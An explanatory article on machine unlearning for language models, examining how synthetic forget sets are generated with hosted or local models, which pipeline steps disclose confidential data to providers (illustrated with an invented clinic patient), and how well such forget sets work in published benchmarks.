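# Using hosted frontier models to generate synthetic forget data for unlearning: when it is acceptable and when it breaches confidentiality

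## Unlearning, forget data and hosted models

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and what the model learns about a person, a novel or a virus is spread across them, so developers can't delete it as a single entry. They have to retrain the model or adjust it, and adjusting it requires examples of what this target model should lose. Increasingly, another language model writes those examples, and confidentiality becomes a problem because an outside company often runs that model.

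### Why a model may have to lose knowledge

The most familiar reason for unlearning is a deletion request. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and in February 2026 the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, described it as one of the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. Under CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, people can exercise this right over the training files and also over a model from which someone could extract their data. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report written for the EDPB, splits erasure into two tasks: deleting the person's data from the training material and removing the influence of those data on the trained model. The first task is ordinary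 file management, and the second is unlearning.

Copyright is another motive for unlearning. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court treated a language model's memorisation of song lyrics as an act of reproduction, separate from its output of lyrics to a user. On that reading, filtering the output would not cure the infringement.

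Developers may want to remove some knowledge from a model because it is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning models to lack capabilities in high-risk domains among the available safeguards, but notes that this also sacrifices some beneficial uses of the same knowledge. Researchers usually test this kind of removal on WMDP, a set of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

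### Why developers rarely retrain

The clean remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Shrishak considers this effective, and practical for small models. For large models, the cost is prohibitive. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Deletion requests also keep arriving. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart. A developer with 30 days to comply with each request cannot handle both in a single training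 run.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by planning for deletion in advance. In the SISA method, the developer divides the training data into shards, trains on each one separately, and later retrains on only the shard that held the deleted record. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, consider even this too computationally demanding for large language models.

Retraining costs less when the model learned the data late. Many institutions fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on their own text. A hospital that did this and kept both the original model and its training notes can repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted record. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built reference models this way and ran all their experiments on two graphics processors. An institution that can do this should estimate the cost of repeating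 the fine-tuning before it considers unlearning.

Everyone else resorts to approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model until it behaves roughly like one that was never trained on the data. Shrishak warns that these methods lack strong guarantees.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most approximate methods fine-tune the target model on two collections of text. The forget set, $D_f$, holds examples that express what the model should lose. The retain set, $D_r$, holds examples that express what it should keep. In slightly different notation, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, write the general objective as

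$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the same two-part loss as the usual one. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples in a set. A loss is a score for the model's behaviour on one example $x$, and training changes $\theta$ to make the sum of the two averages as small as possible. The retain loss is normally the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next words a high probability. The forget loss works the other way: it is low when the model does badly on the example.

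The simplest forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Training with it is known as gradient ascent. If the answer to a question is a single word and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. With the signs reversed, the lower probability has the lower loss, −4.6 against −0.11, so training drives the probability down. This loss has no lower limit. As the probability approaches zero, the reward for lowering it further keeps growing, and the damage spreads to unrelated abilities. The retain term is meant to counter this, but has limited success. Maini and colleagues saw models begin to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when the method also trained on retain data.

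Later methods change the forget loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and the gradient shrinks once the answer is much less likely than under the original model. Other methods train the model to answer the forget-set questions with some version of "I do not know".

None of these changes reduces the objective's dependence on the forget set. The objective is an average over examples and contains no description of the person or subject to be forgotten, so a fact that no example expresses has no direct effect on the parameter updates.

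### Whole subjects and single records

Xu and colleagues distinguish domain-level unlearning, which removes a whole subject, from instance-level unlearning, which removes particular statements or records. In the domain-level case, a function $\phi$ assigns every passage in the training corpus to a subject, and the forget set is every passage $x$ for which $\phi(x)$ is the chosen subject, such as "Harry Potter". For instance-level unlearning, their toy example is the sentence "Ron is 16 years old", and their practical one is clinical records.

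Papers define "instance level" differently. Maini and colleagues use it for removing the answer to one specific question, and call removing everything about a person "entity level". Xu and colleagues define "instance level" more broadly, so one patient's notes are an instance-level target in their sense.

Any capable language model has been trained on a great deal of text about Harry Potter, so it can write examples from only the name of the series. No outside model should have been trained on a given patient's notes, so the patient's name would not be enough.

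### Why the original text is not enough

The text a model learned from is often unavailable for use as a forget set. Developers seldom publish their pre-training corpora, and an institution that downloaded a finished model never had the corpus. The law does not always require anyone to keep it. Under CNIL's guidance, an organisation that cannot identify the people in its training data need not store those data merely to answer later requests. For hazardous knowledge, there may be no ready-made collection. Zhu and colleagues recount that building WMDP required defining a threat model, choosing subfields and filtering databases by hand.

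Even when the original text still exists, it is usually too narrow to serve as the forget set. A model can stop completing the original sentence but still reveal the fact when asked in a different way. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed on several popular benchmarks that small, innocent changes to the test questions brought back supposedly unlearned information. Xu and colleagues therefore define an ideal forget set that contains the original passages and every paraphrase or logical consequence that carries the same information.

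Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, measured how much a wider training set improves unlearning. They listed 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster and asked for each one directly ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?") and in reverse ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"). After NPO training on an older set of questions, a three-billion-parameter Llama model still revealed 16% of the facts under direct questioning and 92% in reverse. The same method on their own training set, which includes reversed questions and 15 rewordings of every question, reduced these figures to 8% and 0%. One of the methods they tested, which scrambles the model's internal activations, barely improved with the better data. The comparison covers only one topic and one model, but the gap is large, and Peleg and colleagues conclude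 that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method.

The same weakness appears with medical text. *AMNESIA* (2026) is a benchmark of 70,560 questions about 8,820 patients. Models that had unlearned one set of questions about a patient still revealed what was in that patient's notes when new questions covered the same material in a different way.

The original data can also be in the wrong form for unlearning. A novel is mostly dialogue and scene-setting, and Zhu and colleagues unlearned Harry Potter better with synthetic textbook prose than with excerpts from the books. A clinical note mixes one person's history with medical language that applies to thousands of other patients, and a forget loss averaged over the whole note pushes the model to forget both. *AMNESIA* found that unlearning the patients with a given disease made the model worse on the remaining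 patients who had it, which suggests that the two are closely linked.

So researchers write new material, mostly questions with answers and paraphrases of both. For a single topic, Peleg and colleagues turned 25 facts into 50 training questions and then 750 variants. Few institutions would pay people to write that much for each deletion request, and a language model does it in minutes.

### TOFU and its invented authors

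The precedent for such question sets is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues released in January 2024. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned smaller models on all 4,000 pairs and tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were fictitious, the researchers knew that the models had learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. None of the four unlearning methods they tried was effective.

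TOFU became a standard benchmark for unlearning. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used either TOFU or WMDP. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed, and the experiments in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) still start from a model fine-tuned on it.

The first prompt used to create TOFU only asked GPT-4 for fictitious authors, and the results were monotonous. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues then added specific attributes for each author to the prompt, including birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations, and the data became much more varied. Information of this kind in a generator's prompt is the seed. A more detailed seed posed no confidentiality risk in TOFU because every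 attribute was made up, but a similar list for a real patient would be the start of a medical record, and sending it to a hosted model could breach confidentiality.

Later question sets were made in the same way but covered different subjects. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about excerpts from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Peleg and colleagues used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for questions about public events, including Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, which are sensitive but thoroughly reported. None of these prompts contained secrets, so their success is weak evidence on whether the same procedure is acceptable for private records. TOFU also omits the step that matters most for private records, which is finding the forget set. Maini and colleagues name this as one of two major challenges in real unlearning, but their benchmark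 provides the set in advance.

### Hosted and local models

GPT-4, Gemini and Claude are hosted models, meaning the provider runs them on machines it owns or rents. The customer's software sends prompts and receives answers through an interface called an API, so every prompt leaves the customer's institution. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025, and API access was the most common form of release, used for 45 of them.

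A local model runs on machines that the institution controls, so prompts stay there. The institution must be able to obtain the model's weights (its trained parameters) and have hardware that can run them. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is still hosted if a hospital sends its prompts to an outside company that runs it, because the text leaves the hospital just as it would if sent to OpenAI.

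For most writing tasks, the choice of generator depends on quality, price and convenience. Forget data add another concern, because the generator must be told something about what the target model should forget. A title is enough for a novel series, but the generator needs the full sentence to reword "Ron is 16 years old". It needs the facts of a patient's admission to write twenty probing questions about it, and the easiest way to supply them is to paste in the clinical note.

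Sending that seed to a hosted model discloses it to the provider, whatever the provider then does with it. The disclosure may be harmless, as with a book title, or lawful under a suitable contract. It may also defeat the purpose of unlearning. If a patient asks a hospital to make its model forget a set of notes, the hospital could copy those notes to another company in the process. It may then have to notify that company of the erasure, as a recipient of the data.

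## What each step of the pipeline sends to the provider

An unlearning project may use language models to extract facts from a source, write questions about them, reword the questions, filter other text for relevance and judge the unlearned model's answers. Each step needs a different prompt and discloses something different. A clinic that uses a local model to write the questions may still send the same facts to the provider in another step.

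An invented case shows where this happens. Carol Dunmore, 58, came to the Westmere Clinic on 3 March 2025 with severe abdominal pain. Dr Brian Stubbs admitted her, diagnosed acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder of haem production, and treated her with infusions of the drug hemin. The clinic later fine-tuned a language model on its notes. Dunmore has asked the clinic to erase her data, so its engineers need a forget set.

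### Writing the forget set

Extraction turns a source into a list of short facts, such as "Dr Stubbs admitted Dunmore on 3 March 2025". For a well-known subject, the generator may be able to produce the list without being sent a source. Peleg and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write the 25 facts for each of their public topics, and ChatGPT to check them. For Dunmore's admission, the clinic has to put the note itself in the prompt, so the provider receives all of it, including details that no question will use, such as a sister's illness. If another company's model checks the list, that company receives the facts as well.

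Prompts for writing questions can be smaller. The engineers can send one fact and get back one question with its answer, such as "What did Dr Stubbs diagnose in Carol Dunmore?" and "Acute intermittent porphyria". This limits what any single prompt discloses, but the calls all come from the same account, and twenty of them together disclose most of the note.

Even a prompt that contains only a question can reveal confidential information, so rewording is less safe than it looks. Peleg and colleagues' reversed questions, for instance, contain the original answer. For Dunmore, one such question would be "Which patient did Dr Stubbs treat for acute intermittent porphyria in March 2025?" It leaves out only the patient's name, which the other questions supply.

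*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for a whole pipeline built on rewording. The method trains the target model on new, deliberately vague answers, rather than lowering the probability of the true answer, so that the model learns to reply fluently without the secret. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes this training text. Four prompts contain a question and instructions to write a variant of it: a plain rewording, a version with added context, one with typing errors and one that reverses the logic. A fifth contains both the question and the original answer, with instructions to write a reply without names, dates, places or other specifics.

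The printed example is a question about the email address of an invented woman, Isabella Marquez. The prompt sent to DeepSeek-V3 contained the address. The new answers refer only to electronic channels in general, so someone inspecting the finished forget set would find her name but not her address.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues report that this synthesis cost about $0.42 per dataset. They ran their experiments on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory, far too little for DeepSeek-V3, so they almost certainly used a hosted version of the model. All the people in their data are invented, so this didn't compromise anyone's privacy. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, so a hospital with enough hardware could run the same pipeline locally.

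On KnowUnDo, a benchmark of invented private details, Xu, Zhao and colleagues used the method to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget 88% of the target items while keeping 74% of the others. With the best competing method, a form of NPO, the model forgot 99% but kept only 45%, and its answers to the forget questions were mostly nonsense. But a clinic that used Xu and Zhao's method with a hosted generator would send the provider Dunmore's diagnosis along with every question about it.

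*ReLearn* also has a model check whether each new answer leaks private information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues wrote the prompt for this check with public figures in mind, so it classes names and birth dates as public. If a clinic copied the prompt, the check would approve text that identifies Dunmore.

Filtering can disclose more than any of these calls. For one of their baselines, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out relevant passages from The Pile and TxT360, two public text collections, so the prompts contained nothing secret. To find every note that mentions Dunmore this way, including one that lists her as another patient's sister, the clinic would have to send all the candidate notes, most of them about people who have not asked for anything. It would get back a yes or no for each. An ordinary text search on the clinic's own computers would find most of the same notes and send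 nothing. A retain set raises the same problem if a hosted model writes it from other patients' notes.

### Judging the unlearned model

Even if the clinic does all of this on its own machines, it still has to test whether the target model has forgotten Dunmore. Many researchers use a hosted model for that test.

The judge usually needs the true answer. If the target model now answers that Dunmore has lupus, it is wrong but has leaked nothing. If it mentions "a rare disorder of haem production", it has leaked the diagnosis without naming it. A judge can't tell these cases apart unless it is given the diagnosis. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, therefore gives GPT-4o-mini the question, the response and the correct answer in a single turn. The judge returns separate scores for refusal, leakage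 and naturalness.

*UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) includes a judging prompt with one slot for the generated text and another for the "forget item", which is the true answer. GPT-4o mini replies "yes" if the text contains the item or enough clues to deduce it. In the clinic's version, the forget-item slot would contain "Carol Dunmore has acute intermittent porphyria". The provider would receive that sentence even if the unlearning had worked and the target model's answer revealed nothing.

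Jeon and colleagues checked phone numbers and social security numbers with fixed text patterns, which need no outside model. They used the hosted judge for names, addresses and hospital records, so a clinic that followed their scheme would send medical facts to the provider. At an earlier stage, they also sent the target model's answers to GPT-4o mini to identify which personal details the answers revealed. The 320 calls cost about one cent, so a budget review would be unlikely to catch them. These data were also all invented.

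Other researchers use the same design with other companies' models. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) sends the question, the target model's output and the true answer to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which replies yes or no. *REDaCT* (2026) sends Claude Sonnet 4.6 the fact to be forgotten and the target model's written reasoning, and repeats part of the judging with GPT-4o. The two judges agreed on 94% of the final answers. Running this cross-check on real patients' data would disclose the same facts to a second company, but the clinic could use invented patients instead.

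Some judging prompts do not identify the true answer. In *Revisiting the Past* (2025), GPT-4o receives it in an unmarked list with several false ones and picks whichever is closest to the target model's output. A reader at the provider would see porphyria among other diagnoses and have to guess which was correct, although a question about hemin would reveal it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues leave the true answer out when they ask GPT-4o to rate fluency and relevance. But they also had GPT-4o rate the original model's outputs for comparison, and those outputs repeated the true answers almost word for word.

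The judge does not have to be hosted. Peleg and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model. *GRACE* (2026) used DeepSeek V4-Flash and compared its verdicts with those of two other open-weight models. The agreement score was 0.66 for whether an answer leaked information and 0.91 for whether the model had preserved an answer it should keep. Leakage is evidently harder to judge, so a clinic should check a sample of the leakage verdicts by hand. Wherever the judge runs, the clinic has to keep the facts about Dunmore for as long as it wants to test for them, which is hard to reconcile with her request.

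### Seeds in order of disclosure

The calls that generate the forget set send the provider whatever is in the seed, and published pipelines start from very different seeds. Some seeds describe no real person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, had GPT-4 make up 12 people with ten attributes each. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a blank clinical note template and a sample, and collected 1,000 invented patient records. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) also uses invented profiles to avoid exposing real people, but concedes that they lack the noise and ambiguity of real personal data. Such data are good for testing an unlearning method but can't make a model forget Dunmore, because they contain no facts about her.

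Zhu and colleagues' textbook pipeline needs only the name of a topic, and Peleg and colleagues work from published facts. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its training prompts around a person's name and uses none of the original text, partly because handling sensitive examples again could expose them. *ReLearn* starts from question-and-answer pairs. The generator for *AMNESIA* received whole patient notes, averaging 716 tokens.

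The table applies each kind of seed to Dunmore. The row on published facts assumes that Dr Stubbs has described her case anonymously in a journal.

| Seed | The clinic's prompt | What a reader at the provider would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing real | "Invent ten patients with rare diseases and write a short clinical note for each." | The clinic wants sample notes. |
| A topic name | "Write a textbook chapter on acute intermittent porphyria." | The clinic is interested in the disease. |
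| Published facts | "Write 20 questions about this case report of a woman with acute intermittent porphyria." | What the journal printed, and a hint that the woman was this clinic's patient. |
| A person's name | "Write 20 questions to test whether our model has forgotten Carol Dunmore." | Dunmore was probably a patient at the clinic, and someone wants her data removed. |
| A question-and-answer pair | "Give a vague answer to this question. Question: What did Dr Brian Stubbs diagnose in Carol Dunmore in March 2025? Original answer: Acute intermittent porphyria." | Her diagnosis, her doctor and the month. |
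| The full record | "Write eight questions and answers from this note", followed by the note. | Her age, admission date, symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and doctor, and anything else in the note. |

The order has exceptions. A question about the time of an appointment may disclose less than a famous patient's name. The less revealing prompts are also less useful for this deletion request. Training on the textbook chapter, for example, would push the clinic's model to forget information about porphyria that its doctors may need, and would do little to make it forget Dunmore.

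### What a name discloses

A name looks like a small disclosure, and *UnPII* scores it as one. Jeon and colleagues propose a risk index for exposed personal details:

$$R=\tanh\Big(0.025\,mn+\sum_{d=1}^{n}\;\prod_{f=1}^{m} s_{df}\,w_{df}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of details exposed and $m = 7$ is the number of risk factors, which include sensitivity and how easily the detail can be linked to other data. Each $s_{df}$ is detail $d$'s score on factor $f$, between 0 and 1, and $w_{df}$ is the weight an organisation gives that score. Tanh keeps the result below 1. Any single detail scores at least tanh(0.175), or about 0.173. A name scores 0.183, while a name with a medical record scores 0.544. These numbers are rough because GPT-4o assigned the factor scores and no legal or privacy expert validated them.

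A bigger weakness for this purpose is that the index doesn't account for who sends the detail. Dunmore's name on a conference badge reveals nothing about her health, but it reveals that she was a patient at the Westmere Clinic if it appears in a prompt from the clinic's account asking for questions to test what a model has forgotten. The prompt also suggests that the clinic trained a model on her notes and that someone wants them removed. If Westmere treated only addiction, her name would nearly disclose the diagnosis.

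Rewording the prompt to hide its purpose would not help much, since a clinic has few other reasons to ask for twenty questions about a private person. Over a year, the prompts would also form a list of patients who had requested deletion.

### Why synthetic questions can still be personal data

A question that a model writes from Dunmore's note is synthetic only in its wording, and the facts in it are still hers. Engineers may assume that such questions are safe to share because a model wrote them, and the word "synthetic" encourages this assumption. In *UIPE* and *UnPII*, the word means that the people do not exist. Many methods cannot avoid using real facts. Gradient ascent and NPO, for example, need the true answer in the forget set.

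A patient may still be identifiable after her name is removed. *AMNESIA* instructed the generator to avoid personal information, but also to write questions that could be answered only from the specific patient's details. For Dunmore, such a question might be "What treatment did the 58-year-old woman with acute intermittent porphyria receive after her admission on 3 March 2025?" Her family, the clinic's staff and anyone who knew that she went into hospital that day could recognise her. Even common details can identify people in combination. Jeon and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's 2000 finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

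Questions can also disclose facts they do not state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient called John, whose regular use of insulin reveals his diabetes. Similarly, the question "How often did Carol Dunmore receive hemin?" reveals that she has porphyria, because doctors use hemin for little else.

Engineers have a reason to include questions about related facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two sets of questions about invented people: one stated personal facts, and the other contained related facts from which the model could infer them. The model forgot the personal facts less well when they applied gradient ascent only to the first set than when they applied it to both. A more effective forget set may therefore disclose more to the provider, because it covers Dunmore's treatment, tests and follow-up visits as well as her diagnosis.

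The generator can also add details. In *ReLearn*'s printed example, the prompt for added context turned the question about Marquez's email address into one about her account at "XYZ Corporation", an employer that the original question did not mention. A similar prompt about Dunmore might produce a question that places her in a psychiatric ward. That detail would be false, but it would still be about an identifiable patient, so the clinic would have to protect it and eventually delete it with the rest of the forget set.

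## Forget sets written by hosted models and how well they work

When the seed is only a topic name, the generator supplies the facts as well as the wording. Zhu et al. and Peleg et al. each built forget sets this way with hosted models, and their results are the best available evidence of what such a model contributes.

### From a topic name to 20,000 sentences

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, to write a textbook on the subject that the target model should forget. The pipeline has four steps:

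1. GPT-4o-mini names ten subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This makes 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five chapters on every bullet point, or 4,000 in all.
4. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

The later prompts are more detailed than the first, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the added detail itself.

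The resulting text is broad and sometimes only loosely related to its subject. One sample from the biosecurity set discusses tea-drinking as a health custom. The biosecurity forget set that experts assembled for WMDP consists of PubMed papers on biological threats. That set is a high standard for comparison, but Zhu and colleagues note that expert curation may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

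### Results against expert-curated sets

To compare forget sets, Zhu and colleagues combine forgetting and collateral damage in one score, the unlearning utility:

$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in the target model's accuracy on questions about the subject, and it should be negative. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests, MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia), and it should stay near zero.

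For example, Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model answered 67.5% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning. After training on the expert set, it answered 30.9% correctly, a relative fall of 54.2%, and its general scores fell by 5.2%, for a utility of 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5. Training on the textbook set also reduced its accuracy to 30.9% but lowered the general scores by 9.4%, for a utility of 22.4.

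The questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. A model that forgot everything about biosecurity and lost nothing else would therefore score about 31 in this example. For cybersecurity, where Mistral started at only 41.5%, such a model would score about 20. Scores can therefore be compared only within a subject.

The table gives the utilities for two target models and three unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget text in a random direction, RR (representation rerouting) turns them away from their original direction, and ELM (erasure of language memory) makes the model less likely to write text that shows knowledge of the subject. For Harry Potter, the comparison set consists of excerpts from the novels.

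| Target model and method | Biosecurity: expert | Biosecurity: textbook | Cybersecurity: expert | Cybersecurity: textbook | Harry Potter: excerpts | Harry Potter: textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 31.6 |
| Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 32.6 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 31.5 |
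| Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 29.4 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 16.3 |

On biosecurity, the expert set did better in five of the six comparisons. The widest gap was for Llama 3 with RMU, which still answered 49% of the questions correctly after training on the textbook set, compared with 28% after training on the expert set. On cybersecurity, the two sets mostly had similar results, except for Mistral with RR, where training on the expert set of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub reduced the mathematics score from 50% to 4%.

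The textbook set has the higher score in all six Harry Potter comparisons, but three of them are unreliable. For Mistral with RR and Llama 3 with ELM, the published test scores are identical for both forget sets, although the utilities differ. For Mistral with RMU, the published test scores imply a utility of about 30 for the excerpts, not 13.6. The textbook set still does better in the other three comparisons. With Llama 3 and RMU, for example, training on the excerpts reduced the mathematics score from 75% to 21%, while training on the textbook set reduced it only to 73%.

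The prompt matters as well as the model. When Zhu and colleagues only asked GPT-4o-mini for key facts about each subject, the resulting forget set worked inconsistently. With RMU, it outperformed the textbook on cybersecurity for Mistral but caused no forgetting on biosecurity for Llama 3.

### Variety in the wording

Zhu and colleagues designed the intermediate steps to make the text more varied. To test this, they removed the steps one after another and measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how much the texts in a set repeat each other's word sequences. A higher score means less variety.

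Removing all the intermediate steps raised Self-BLEU from 0.76 to 0.93 for biosecurity and lowered average utility from 17.8 to 14.2. Utility fell from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter and barely changed for cybersecurity.

Results differ widely between methods, which the averages don't show. On biosecurity, RMU worked best with the least varied set for both target models. With RR, the same set reduced Llama 3's utility from 21.4 to 5.0. A developer can't assume that more variety will help without testing it with the chosen method.

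Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, explain more clearly why repetitive wording can be a problem. They trained a Llama 2 model to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. Nearly all the questions about the authors' full names had the same form, and nearly all the answers were "The full name of the author is" followed by the name. Gradient ascent mostly suppressed the stock phrase. When the researchers supplied that phrase, the model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on questions of the same form about other authors also brought the forgotten names back.

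Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways, and discarded any version that changed the meaning. After 25 steps of unlearning on these questions, supplying the stock phrase recovered 30% of the names, and after further steps it recovered none. Fine-tuning on similar questions no longer brought the names back either. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which reduced the damage. Its average score on the authors it should remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after training on the original questions.

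Hosted models can write such variants on a large scale. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to paraphrase TOFU's 4,000 questions. The model received the questions with their answers and wrote 52,916 paraphrases of the questions, using a list of 25 paraphrase types.

### SUITE and the three forms of question

Rewording a question doesn't change its direction, because the question still gives the topic and asks for the fact. Peleg and colleagues varied the direction as well as the wording in SUITE, the collection that includes their Challenger questions. SUITE also covers the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal arrangement that gave others control of her affairs.

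The prompt for the 25 facts on each topic takes only the topic's name as input and includes a long list of rules. Each fact must contain a single detail, and answers should be one to four words long. A question about a distance must specify the unit. The rules exclude questions that a model could answer correctly half the time by guessing, such as which of two boosters failed. The researchers also reviewed the facts by hand.

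Each fact has a direct question and a reversed one for training, and an indirect question that appears only in the test. The indirect question omits the topic's name, so the model has to work out which event it refers to. For example, one asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question has 15 variants, of which ten are paraphrases and five are fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, to prevent the target model from merely learning to recognise one writer's style.

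Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if none of these questions reveals it. By this worst-case measure, their Llama model leaked 96% of the Challenger facts after NPO training on the older question set, but 12% after NPO training on SUITE. With PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, leakage fell from 92% to 36%.

The reversed questions that SUITE added probably account for most of the reduction in leakage, since NPO with the older-style set failed mainly on reversed questions. SUITE also added a much broader retain set, with questions that resemble the forget questions in form or vocabulary, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. Paraphrasing alone does not explain the improvement, because the older-style set already had 15 variants of every direct question.

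RMU did not benefit. It leaked 100% of the facts after training on either set, although it revealed only 8% under direct questions after training on SUITE. In a test with the older set, RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", whatever the question was about. A method that responds to the name will miss questions that leave it out. The leaks also weaken Zhu and colleagues' results for RMU, because a low multiple-choice score does not rule out leaks under other kinds of question.

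The 12% for NPO is also favourable, because Peleg and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the Challenger topic. When they unlearned all four topics in sequence, NPO leaked 29% of the facts on average and 80% of those about the Salem witch trials. Their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse politely, leaked 3% on average.

SUITE contains only published facts, but some are still sensitive. It gathers 25 facts about Jobs's cancer and 25 about the most painful period of Spears's life in files that anyone can download. The retain set for Spears also has 50 questions about the conservatorship of the actress Amanda Bynes, who is not an unlearning target. Unlearning can also introduce harmful falsehoods into a model's answers. When Peleg and colleagues asked a model trained with NPO about Spears's 2007 crisis, its answer described a fabricated sexual scandal.

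### Hosted and smaller generators compared

Some evidence suggests that what a forget set covers matters more than how well it is written. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that RMU and NPO still worked well with forget text that was reworded, partly masked or watermarked, as long as the essential meaning survived. A smaller model might therefore be able to write an adequate forget set. The finding is compatible with the benefits of variety, because the experiments tested whether degraded text does harm, not whether additional forms of the text help.

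Zhu and colleagues tested this by running the full textbook pipeline with GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as generators. They used each of the three sets to unlearn both Mistral and Llama 3, so each of these models was also trained on text it had generated itself. The table shows the resulting utilities, all with the RR method.

| Generator | Biosecurity, target Mistral | Biosecurity, target Llama 3 | Harry Potter, target Mistral | Harry Potter, target Llama 3 |
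|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 | 21.4 | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Mistral | 29.0 | 18.1 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 32.3 | 34.0 |

For Harry Potter, the choice of generator made almost no difference. For biosecurity, Mistral's text worked better than GPT-4o-mini's on Mistral and came within half a point of the expert set. It was somewhat less effective on Llama 3. Llama 3's text was the weakest for both targets. After training on it, Mistral still answered 49% of the biosecurity questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 53%. Zhu and colleagues do not explain this shortfall, and it is hard to know how general it is because the comparison used only one unlearning method.

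All three generators date from 2024, and both hosted and open-weight models have improved greatly since. The exact scores therefore matter less than the finding that a small open-weight model could match a hosted one on some subjects.

More recently, Yoon and colleagues repeated their rewording with Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o, and the unlearned model resisted relearning nearly as well. Xu and colleagues also found that the target model's own text about Harry Potter was more relevant than text from Llama 3 or Qwen2.5.

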